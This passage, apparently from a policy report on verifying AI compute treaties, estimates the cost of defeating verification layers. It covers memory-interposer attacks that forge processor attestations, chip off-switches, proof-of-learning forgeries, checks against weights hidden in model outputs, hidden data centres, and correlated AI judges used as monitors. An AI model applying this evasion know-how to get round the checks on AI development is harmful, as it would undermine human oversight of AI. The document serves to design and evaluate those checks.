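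Even when the designs are identical, each enclosure the evader opens carries some separate risk of exposure, because technicians make mistakes. If 5 percent of the opened enclosures show a trace that inspectors would notice, a random sample of 60 will expose the evader about 95 percent of the time, as in Shavit's example. If careful work reduces the share to 0.1 percent, the same sample will expose the evader 6 percent of the time. The per-unit cost therefore depends on how much risk the evader will accept, so an analyst who times a technician opening one enclosure also has to estimate how often an enclosure opened that way would pass inspection.

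## What would it cost to defeat the AI verification layers proposed so far?

The evidence on cost varies greatly between layers. Researchers have broken the attestation of commercial processors and listed what their equipment cost. The most ambitious off-switch for AI chips is still only a proposal, and the cost of a hidden data centre can only be estimated from market prices.

### Definitions based on budgets

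Some writers on AI hardware already define protection by the cost of defeating it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure tamper-proof if tampering is impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor", and tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all.

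Under these definitions, whether an enclosure is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on who might attack it as well as on the hardware. Defeating the sealed enclosures at the invented site costs $40 million. They would be tamper-proof if the richest likely evader were a company willing to spend $10 million, but only tamper-resistant if a government with $1 billion were also a concern.

Neither definition includes the risk of getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues treat that risk separately, using a classification from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend even more and don't care who finds out. The cost to evade, C(q), suits the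 covert setting best. An attacker who is indifferent to discovery accepts a q of 1, so a seal that only records tampering adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost.

The definitions don't include dollar figures, and there is little evidence for estimating them for enclosures around AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that researchers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the work on hardware security concerns smartcards and small controllers, which use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without letting tools in. Engineers also need access to replace failed parts, and even rare false alarms from a sensor would interrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

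It isn't clear whether physical attacks on chips are becoming cheaper overall. Electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits and ion beams that can alter them are falling in price. But circuits are also shrinking and gaining layers, which makes the security features harder to find and reach.

### Attestation

The best evidence on cost is for attestation, and it suggests that an evader with physical access to today's hardware can defeat it cheaply. This evidence comes from attacks on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep their data encrypted in memory and can attest to what is running inside them. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one, SEV-SNP. Cloud companies use them to keep customers' data private even from the companies' own staff.

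In September and October 2025, university researchers disclosed three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. One of them, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It let the team extract sensitive information from protected servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), it could also corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. It worked on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

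The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, obtained a signing key, which is more useful to a treaty evader. With less than $1,000 of equipment, the team extracted the key from an SGX machine in under 45 minutes and used it to forge attestations, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000.

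*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. The team again spent less than $1,000, buying second-hand equipment and building the interposer with little more than tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign any report they liked. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack took about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed Intel's check at the highest trust level even though the configuration it described was nonsense.

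All three attacks require physical access to the server. A state cheating in its own data centre has that access unless seals or resident inspectors keep its technicians away from the machines.

#### Parts and research

These prices cover equipment but not labour, which may cost far more. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fourth attack, lists $159 of parts for one interposer system and states that the figure excludes research and assembly labour. If the paper's nine authors had each worked on it for four months at $300,000 a year, the labour would have cost $900,000, more than 5,000 times as much as the parts. The four months are a guess, since the paper doesn't report how long the work took.

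A later evader, though, would not have to spend most of that $900,000. The DDRop team has published its circuit diagrams, board files and firmware, so an evader with the same hardware can start from a working design. Research cost is the right figure for an unpublished attack, but an evader using a published one pays only for parts, assembly and any work needed to adapt the method to the site.

Estimates of equipment costs can also be badly wrong. Earlier work estimated that this kind of memory interposer set-up cost around $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call vastly overestimated. Their own set-up cost less than a hundredth of that, partly because they used outdated instruments not designed for the job. A treaty body that relied on the earlier figure would have thought the attack was beyond hobbyists.

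The cost per chip depends on how inspectors check the signatures. A key extracted from one Intel machine can sign forged reports for any other, so if inspectors accept any valid Intel signature, the evader needs to attack only one machine. Inspectors could instead list the processors at each site and accept only those processors' keys. Chuang and colleagues describe a similar defence, in which users trust only processors known to be in secure places.

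Suppose the 10,000 chips at the invented site are in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and the evader has to extract one key per server. At 15 minutes per key and $150 an hour, extraction would take about 313 hours and cost about $47,000. That is just under $5 a chip, compared with the invented figure of $1,000 a chip for attestation. This estimate excludes the labour of opening each server and hiding the traces, which could easily cost more than extracting the key.

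#### From processors to AI chips

The attacks broke the attestation of Intel and AMD processors, which run the servers that house AI chips. The researchers did not extract a key from an AI chip, but Chuang and colleagues passed off an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it. An inspector can therefore be misled even when an AI chip's own attestation is secure, if the processor that relays the chip's reports is compromised.

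Nobody has shown that such a forgery would survive treaty inspection. Today's attestations describe a machine and the software it started with. A treaty would also need accurate logs of what each chip did over many months, and inspectors could compare those logs with power use and network traffic. The experiments are good evidence that breaking this part of the layer is cheap, but they don't establish the cost of hiding a six-month training run.

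#### What the makers have fixed

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from their guarantees. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), or for the memory attack that members of the Battering RAM team reported, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. These positions are reasonable for products whose customers trust the data centre's guards, but under a treaty the guards would work for the party being verified.

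The underlying weakness remained in late 2026. The processors always encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to existing processors can change this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) confirms that a fix requires different encryption hardware. Intel's earlier desktop version of SGX resisted these attacks, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel weakened the encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers.

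DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, works on current DDR5 servers and relies on a different gap. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the processor can check that data is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. On TDX, the researchers made a virtual machine they controlled pass attestation as a trusted one, which is close to what a treaty evader would want.

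In October 2026 Intel said it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, but they are in its Versal line, not the server processors that researchers had attacked.

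Chipmakers repair some flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needed physical access. The attack fell outside the guarantee, but AMD released updates for it in December 2025. AMD also issued firmware updates for a software attack that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware.

Software attacks may matter more to a treaty than interposers do, because an evader can carry them out without opening the server, so a seal wouldn't prevent them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation keys from AMD's Milan processors, an older generation.

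Some users of these processors now ask for proof that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre. Intel has published a scheme in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, although *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the necessary tools had not yet shipped. The signature is worthless if the operator is the one evading verification, so treaty inspectors would themselves have to vouch for the machines, and would then depend on their seals and cameras.

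### Off-switches in chips

An off-switch stops a chip from working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. It prevents violations more than it detects them, but it still adds to an evader's costs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data, and halts that operation when the block's allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the authority returns a licence that is valid only for that number.

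Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so a manufacturer could include 10,000 of them using about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. This redundancy makes an attack expensive, because the attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, in which the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

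The main adversary in the design is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret $1 billion project, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. The $1 billion is the attacker's assumed budget, and Petrie doesn't estimate what unlocking the chips would cost.

The assumption does imply how strong each block has to be. To exhaust $1 billion on 10,000 chips, unlocking must cost at least $100,000 per chip, ignoring development costs. If the attacker has to disable 5,000 blocks on each chip, that is only $20 per block. An attack that altered the circuits one block at a time might well cost more than that. If each block took ten minutes, an invented figure, each chip would take 833 hours, and 10,000 chips would occupy about 950 machines running continuously for a year.

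Mistakes add to the cost. If each alteration has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance that a chip survives 5,000 of them is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent. The attacker would ruin nearly 150 chips for each one unlocked. At 99.99 percent, about 61 percent of the chips would survive. The cost per chip therefore depends heavily on the success rate, which nobody has measured because the chip hasn't been built.

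Redundancy protects much less against an attack that works on every block at once. Stealing the authority's signing key would have a high fixed cost, but the thief could then issue unlimited licences at almost no cost per chip. A flaw in the blocks' shared design or a back door added at the factory could have a similar effect. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties, using different keys for different batches, auditing samples of finished chips and mixing several block designs.

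One of these alternative designs uses no cryptography and includes an estimate of the effort needed to defeat it. The block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After about five years, an attacker who has kept every licence knows roughly half the secret and has to guess the other 25 bits of a new licence. That takes up to 2^25 (about 34 million) guesses, or a little over a year at one guess per second. This estimate holds only if the attacker can't disable the circuit that enforces the one-second delay.

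Older chips may limit how much an off-switch can add to the cost of evasion. If an evader can still buy a chip without an off-switch for $30,000 or $45,000, it has no reason to spend $100,000 unlocking a new chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing unprotected chips in growing numbers, so the later off-switches are introduced, the more unprotected chips will already exist.

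### Claims about training

Even if the chips' logs are accurate, inspectors still have to check that the logged training produced the declared model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the developer save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier then repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match. The paper defines the method as secure if forging a proof takes at least as much work as honestly training the model.

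This guarantee would be unusually useful for a treaty. The forbidden run at the hypothetical site uses 10,000 chips for six months, or about 44 million chip-hours, which would cost about $88 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If forging a proof of a permitted run of the same size took as much computing as the forbidden run, the evader would pay another $88 million. It would also need another 10,000 chips, because the forbidden run already occupies all the chips at the site. If forging took 1 percent as much computing, the evader could do it with 100 additional chips over the same six months.

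The guarantee held for about a year, until Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) that an attacker could construct a false training history that passed the check using less compute than training. The attack exploits the small differences that the verifier has to tolerate because the same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original inventors, found forgeries that needed less compute and worked against more versions of the check. They argued that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

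These papers refuted a claimed minimum cost, as one would expect from Herley's argument. Their results come from small models, so they do not establish what it would cost to forge the training history of a leading one.

Later methods require more evidence or reduce the tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires the developer to hand over a full training record and adds tests, such as checking whether the saved models have memorized the data they had supposedly just been trained on. These tests caught all the forgeries known from earlier research, which is encouraging but is evidence only about known attacks.

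In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* how to produce exactly the same training results across three types of Nvidia chip. They did this for two networks, the larger with 117 million parameters (the numbers a network learns). Requiring an exact match leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit, but the method needs extra computing and storage.

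Cryptography could set a real minimum on the cost of evasion, subject to the usual assumptions about what attackers can compute. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) showed how a developer can prove it carried out training correctly without revealing the model or its data. For a network with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. A leading model has many thousands of times as many parameters, so inspectors would more likely rerun samples of the logged work. The $20 million figure for defeating that check is invented rather than measured.

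### Checks on model outputs

An agreement might let a state run a powerful model only in declared data centres. Someone who controlled a server there could try to smuggle out the model's weights (its parameters) by hiding them in ordinary answers, for instance by slightly changing the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that recomputes the model's answers and checks whether an honest server could have produced each word, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.

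In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long.

The check delays the attacker, and the value of that delay depends on the period T. Suppose smuggling out a model takes 20 days without the check and 4,000 days, or about 11 years, with it. If T is two years, this path can't succeed and its cost is infinite. But if the attacker can compress the weights to a tenth of their size, the theft takes 400 days and can again succeed within T, at little extra expense.

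The slowdown applies only to weights hidden in answers. It does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, or an attacker from using an unmonitored network connection. It also depends on a trusted computer to recompute the answers and an accurate record of what the server sent. The 200-fold figure was measured for only one of several evasion paths, and bribing a technician may cost far less.

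### Hidden capacity

An evader can avoid all these layers by building a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Most of what it needs has a market price, so its cost is easier to estimate than the cost of defeating a chip.

Chips are the largest expense. At $30,000 each, 10,000 of them cost $300 million. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that traders in China were selling racks of Nvidia's B200 chips, which American export controls had banned there, for about 50 percent more than similar products cost in the United States. At that premium, 10,000 smuggled chips would cost $450 million. Smugglers could have supplied that many. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

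A treaty could make the premium much higher or lower. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that inspectors could track every new chip, because so few companies can make them, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Smuggled chips might then cost several times the old price. But a state that expected a treaty could buy chips beforehand at the normal price and not declare them.

There may already be enough untraced chips for this. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips.

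The building and its electricity cost less than the chips. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt for construction, power supply and cooling, a 10-megawatt site costs $120 million. Running it for six months takes about 44 million kilowatt-hours, which costs $3.5 million at 8 cents each. With the chips, the total is between about $424 million and $574 million before any spending on disguise, so the $600 million in the invented case is at least plausible. The evader keeps the chips and the building after the run.

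Much less is known about how likely detection would be after this spending. The estimate that satellites find sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones comes from a single analysis using Joshua Clymer's program for classifying satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained none between 3.2 and 10, and detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a program working from public images.

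The physical differences between large and small data centres are a reason to expect some such limit. A 10-megawatt data centre needs large cooling towers or water-cooled plant, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,000 square metres have cooling towers, so such a small building with so much cooling equipment looks odd from above. A 1-megawatt data centre can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt one fits entirely in a 12-metre container. Electricity records have a similar limit, because the steady demand of a large data centre resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine or some factories, while a small one is lost among millions of ordinary customers.

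An evader could therefore split the 10,000 chips among ten sites of about 1 megawatt each. At the assumed price per megawatt, the buildings would cost the same $120 million. Data would have to travel between sites, which would slow training, and more people would know the secret. Moving the chips into an existing factory with its own cooling towers might work as well. No one has published an estimate of what either disguise would cost at a stated risk of detection.

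### Demonstrated, estimated and assumed

The table sorts the figures by the evidence behind them. "Demonstrated" means researchers carried out the attack on real hardware or models. "Estimated" means someone calculated the figure from measurements or market prices. "Assumed" means the figure is only a starting point.

| Layer | Figure | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation (Battering RAM) | Under €50 in parts | Demonstrated on server processors | Research, labour, hiding the tampering |
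| Attestation (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Under $1,000 in equipment | Demonstrated on server processors | The same, and AI chips' own keys |
| Attestation (DDRop) | $159 in parts | Demonstrated on server processors | The same |
| Attestation at 1,250 servers | About $47,000 in labour | Estimated from TEE.fail's 15 minutes | Opening servers, risk of exposure |
| Enclosures for AI chips | $40M for 10,000 chips | Assumed | Any test on AI hardware |
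| Off-switch | Withstands a $1B project | Assumed; nobody has built the chip | Cost of stealing keys or finding a common flaw |
| Proof-of-learning | Forging costs at least as much as training | Refuted on small models | Cost of forgery for a leading model |
| Re-running logged work | $20M | Assumed | Any measurement at scale |
| Checks on outputs | Theft over 200 times slower | Demonstrated on a 30-billion-parameter model | Every other way to remove the weights |
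| Hidden site: 10,000 chips | $300M to $450M | Estimated from market prices | Prices under a treaty |
| Hidden site: building and electricity | About $124M | Assumed unit prices | Disguise |
| Hidden site: size that satellites may miss | Below about 10 megawatts | Estimated from one analysis | Deliberate concealment, secret intelligence methods |

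## How do the costs of several layers combine?

An evader at a treaty site would face several layers of verification. The cost of an evasion path is the sum of the costs of defeating each layer that the path requires. At the hypothetical site, a path that requires defeating both attestation ($15 million) and inspection ($20 million) costs $35 million. If several paths are open, the evader takes the cheapest one whose risk of exposure it will accept.

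Detection probabilities combine differently. A violation stays hidden only if every layer misses it, so the analyst multiplies the chances of a miss and subtracts the result from one:

**P(detection) = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)**

Here d₁ to dₙ are the detection probabilities of the separate layers. At the invented site, attestation, the sealed enclosures and inspection catch the violation with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 if the evader leaves them alone, and people reveal it with probability 0.1. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.054, so the site's detection probability is about 0.95. This holds only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by another.

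Nuclear analysts have used similar arithmetic. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues compare the routes by which a state could acquire material for a weapon. Experts score each step from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost. The analyst averages each step's three scores and adds the averages along the route. Separately, the analyst multiplies the chances that the inspectors' measures miss each step.

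Analysts can also work backwards from an overall detection goal to a target for each layer. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes an IAEA tool that helps them do this for the individual steps of a route. By the multiplication rule, three independent layers that must together catch 90 percent of violations need to catch only about 54 percent each. But if one flaw defeats two of them, the site has only the third layer, which catches about 54 percent of violations.

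### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed a diagram for this kind of calculation. The attacker's goal is at the top, and branches lead down to the steps that could achieve it. In one example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. Any one of these is enough, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest method. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so the costs of those two steps add.

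At the invented site, the evader wants to complete the forbidden training run with a risk of exposure no higher than 0.10. The evader can defeat all three layers for $75 million ($15 million + $40 million + $20 million) or build a secret data centre for $600 million. The cost of evasion is the smaller of the two, $75 million.

Two analysts may draw different trees for the same set of attacks, but Mauw and Oostdijk proved in *Foundations of Attack Trees* that both trees give the same cost for the cheapest attack. If the evader had a second way of defeating the enclosures, for $50 million, an analyst could choose the cheaper way and then add the cost of attestation, or add that cost to each way and then choose the cheaper total. Both methods give $55 million. The total for the inspectors' own costs, however, can depend on how the analyst draws the tree. If one guard can stop two attacks, a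 calculation that adds up costs from the bottom of the tree may count the guard twice.

In a tree that contains only costs, the cheapest attack may also be one that rarely works. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues consider a competitor that wants to steal a software company's code. A network attack costs $11,000 and succeeds 0.27 percent of the time, while a burglary costs $101,000 and succeeds 45 percent of the time. A thief who looked only at cost would choose the network attack. Buldas and colleagues therefore calculate cost and success together. Where an attack needs several steps, they add the costs and multiply the chances of success. Where the thief can choose between attacks, they take the one with the highest expected profit after penalties, which here is the burglary.

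They acknowledge that choosing separately at each branch may miss the best attack overall, and that the multiplication assumes the steps are independent. An analyst can avoid the first problem by listing every complete combination of choices, which is easy for a site with three layers.

### The evasion cost curve

The evader at the invented site can defeat or leave alone each of the three layers, which gives eight combinations.

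| Layers defeated | Cost | Detection probability | Cheapest at some level of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.946 | Yes |
| Attestation | $15M | 0.892 | Yes |
| Inspection | $20M | 0.82 | Yes |
| Attestation and inspection | $35M | 0.64 | Yes |
| Enclosures | $40M | 0.865 | No |
| Attestation and enclosures | $55M | 0.73 | No |
| Enclosures and inspection | $60M | 0.55 | Yes |
| All three | $75M | 0.10 | Yes |

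The evader would never defeat the enclosures alone for $40 million, because defeating the other two layers costs $35 million and leaves a much lower risk. The same comparison rules out the $55 million combination. The remaining six form a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without being worse on the other. *Pareto Efficient Solution of Attack-Defence Trees* (2015) warns that minimising cost alone, or maximising the chance of success alone, can lead to poor choices, and calculates the whole front instead.

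These six combinations are the steps of the evasion cost curve. An evader who accepts a risk of 0.70 pays $35 million, because no cheaper combination brings the risk down that far. One who accepts a risk between 0.10 and just under 0.55 pays $75 million. Inspectors often can't tell whether a government would tolerate a risk of 0.15 or 0.50, but they don't need to here because the cost is the same for both.

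The curve applies only if the evader chooses a level of risk before spending anything. The $35 million combination includes attestation and the $60 million one does not, so an evader who had already defeated attestation and inspection, and then wanted a lower risk, would have to add the enclosures and pay $75 million in total. A real curve would have slopes as well as steps, because an evader can do part of a job, for instance by opening the enclosures quickly and leaving more traces.

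The cost of evasion also depends on what the evader can find out before paying. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives an example with two components, either of which can bring down a system. Each component fails by chance with probability 0.5, and an attacker can exploit a failure for a cost of 10. An attacker who has to pay before knowing which components have failed can spend 10 for a 50 percent chance of success or 20 for a 75 percent chance. An attacker who can check first gets the 75 percent chance without ever spending more than 10. The average cost is then 7.5, because a quarter of the time neither component has failed and the attacker spends nothing.

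Something similar could happen at the treaty site. Inspection misses the violation 30 percent of the time, perhaps because the inspectors sometimes lack the computers to re-run much of the logged work. If an informant tells the evader when the inspectors will be short of computers, the evader can wait until then, defeat only attestation for $15 million, and face a risk of 0.64, a level that would otherwise cost $35 million to reach. The evader's cost would also include the informant's pay and the delay.

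Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treats the maximum cost and the average cost as separate measures. The maximum suits an attacker with a fixed budget and one attempt, while the average suits one who attacks many similar systems. A state planning a single secret training run is closer to the attacker with one attempt, but Schechter's "cost to break" uses the average.

### The cheapest path outside the site

An evader who accepts a risk of only 0.10 has to defeat all three layers, so making any one of them $1 million harder to defeat raises the cost to evade by $1 million. This holds until the total reaches $600 million. Beyond that, nothing the inspectors do at the declared site raises the cost to evade, because the evader can build the secret data centre for $600 million instead. For example, if new enclosures cost $1 billion to defeat instead of $40 million, getting past all three layers would cost $1.035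 billion. Cheating at the declared site would cost $960 million more than before, but the cost to evade would rise by only $525 million.

Schneier's safe has the same kind of limit. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, raising the bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten the person instead. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) plots the defender's spending against the cost of the attacker's cheapest response. On such a graph, spending on the declared site would stop having any effect at $600 million.

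The ceiling applies only if the secret site is safe enough for the evader. If the secret site had a 30 percent chance of exposure, an evader who would accept only 20 percent could not use it, so further hardening of the declared site would still raise that evader's costs. If the secret site had a 5 percent chance of exposure, it would be the only option for an evader who would not accept the 10 percent risk from people at the declared site.

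Nobody has a good way to estimate this probability. Listner and colleagues call the equivalent problem for undeclared nuclear plants unsolved. In the simplest approach they consider, the analyst assumes that inspectors using every available measure miss 10 percent of violations at undeclared plants, because that is the figure for declared ones. They concede that such a number is almost impossible to validate.

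The ceiling also falls as the violation gets smaller. The secret site costs $60,000 per chip. If that rate holds at every size, and the fixed and per-chip costs of defeating the layers stay the same, the two paths compare as follows.

| Chips used | Defeating all three layers | Secret site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $75M | $600M |
| 1,000 | $39M | $60M |
| 100 | $35.4M | $6M |

Below 625 chips, the secret site is cheaper, so an evader has no reason to spend $35 million developing methods to cheat at the declared site. Making the declared site harder to cheat at would not affect the evader's costs for a violation this small.

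Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by considering what inspectors can detect. They divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored chips obey the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden ones becomes impractical first. Yet the eight proposals they compare concentrate on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still recommend work on all three tasks, because progress on finding hidden chips may be harder. Their recommendation is reasonable for large violations, where cheating at the declared site is still by far the cheaper option and hardening the site raises the evader's costs.

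### One key for two layers

The calculations so far assume that the evader needs a separate method for each layer. Suppose instead that the chips use one key to sign both their attestations and the logs that inspectors re-run. An evader who steals the key for $12 million can then attest to permitted software and sign false logs that pass when re-run. This is a shared weakness, a single flaw that defeats two or more layers at once. Chuang and colleagues have forged attestations with a key extracted from an Intel server, but the price and the effect on inspection in this example are invented.

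| Risk the evader accepts | Cost with separate methods | Cost with the stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Impossible at this site | Impossible at this site |
| 0.10 to 0.55 | $75M | $52M |
| 0.55 to 0.64 | $60M | $52M |
| 0.64 to 0.82 | $35M | $12M |
| 0.82 to 0.892 | $20M | $12M |
| 0.892 to 0.946 | $15M | $12M |
| 0.946 or more | $0 | $0 |

A risk of 0.64 now costs the evader $12 million instead of $35 million, and a risk of 0.10 costs $52 million instead of $75 million. The key also changes which improvements are worth making. Even if inspectors made attestation ten times harder to defeat by other means, the evader would still steal the key. Protecting the key better would help until stealing it cost $35 million, when the evader would go back to defeating the two layers separately.

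The cost of the 0.10 risk falls by $23 million for two reasons. First, the key costs less than the known method of evading either layer, so both layers were overrated even on their own. Rating each at $12 million lowers the sum by $11 million, to $64 million. Second, the evader pays for the key once and uses it on both layers, which removes the other $12 million.

Adding up the layers' costs misses that second saving. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) shows the error in a small example. An attacker has two tasks. Either step A, which costs 3, or step B, which costs 2, completes the first. Either step B or step C, which costs 4, completes the second. Adding the cost of the cheapest step for each task gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the attacker can do B once and complete both tasks for 2.

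Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately count a repeated step every time it occurs. This is right for per-unit costs, but a fixed cost, such as the price of a stolen key, should count only once.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest attack is NP-hard when steps are shared, so no known method is sure to stay fast as attack trees grow. This hardly matters for a treaty site, because six layers can be defeated or left alone in only 64 combinations, and a computer can check them all. It is much harder to know which steps the layers share.

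### What happens if inspectors still multiply

Inspectors who don't know about the key would conclude that an evader with $12 million can't afford to defeat even attestation, so the site would catch the violation with probability 0.946. The true probability is 0.64, which gives the evader a 36 percent chance of escaping, nearly seven times the roughly 5 percent the inspectors expect. Inspectors who rated the site by cost wouldn't know about the key either, and would think that lowering the probability of detection to 0.64 costs an evader almost three times as much as it does.

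If the inspectors learn that the key could be stolen, the only new number they need to correct the cost of evasion is the price of stealing it. They add that path to the list and look for the cheapest again. To correct the detection probability, they also need to know how likely it is that the evader has the key. Suppose they put this at 20 percent. If they lower the ratings of attestation and inspection to 0.40 and 0.56 and multiply the misses as before, they get an overall detection probability of 0.905. The correct answer is 0.885, because both layers fail together when the evader has the key. The difference is small, but both figures overstate the probability of detecting an evader who has decided to steal the key, which is still 0.64.

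Multiplying miss rates causes far larger errors when the layers are strong. Engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two layers each miss one violation in 100. If they were independent, both would miss about one in 10,000. With a beta factor of 10 percent, both miss about 0.001 + 0.009², or 11 in 10,000. A third layer with the same common cause would reduce this only to 10 in 10,000, whereas multiplication would give one in a million.

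The same paper cites a case in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent judges. If each judge missed 30 percent of violations, nine independent judges would all miss about 2 in 100,000, but two would both miss 9 percent. A treaty body that used AI systems to read logs could underestimate how many violations it would miss by counting each system as an independent layer.

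The cost of evasion also depends less on whether the layers are independent when the evader wants a low risk of detection. Each of the three layers at the invented site catches the violation at least half the time on its own, so an evader who accepts a risk below 0.5 has to defeat all of them, whether or not they tend to miss the same things. At higher levels of risk, calculating the cost also involves multiplying the layers' chances of missing the violation, which assumes they are independent. Inspection alone catches 70 percent of violations. If the other layers and the staff caught only violations that inspection would have caught anyway, an evader who accepted a risk of 0.70 would pay nothing, instead of the $35 million on the curve.

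Evasion cost accounts for a known weakness shared by several layers better than detection probability does, particularly when the evader is cautious. This is because inspectors calculate the cost by listing the evader's options and assuming that the evader takes the best one. A worst-case detection probability would have the same advantage, but inspectors would need the same list of methods and prices to calculate it.

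### Weaknesses nobody has found

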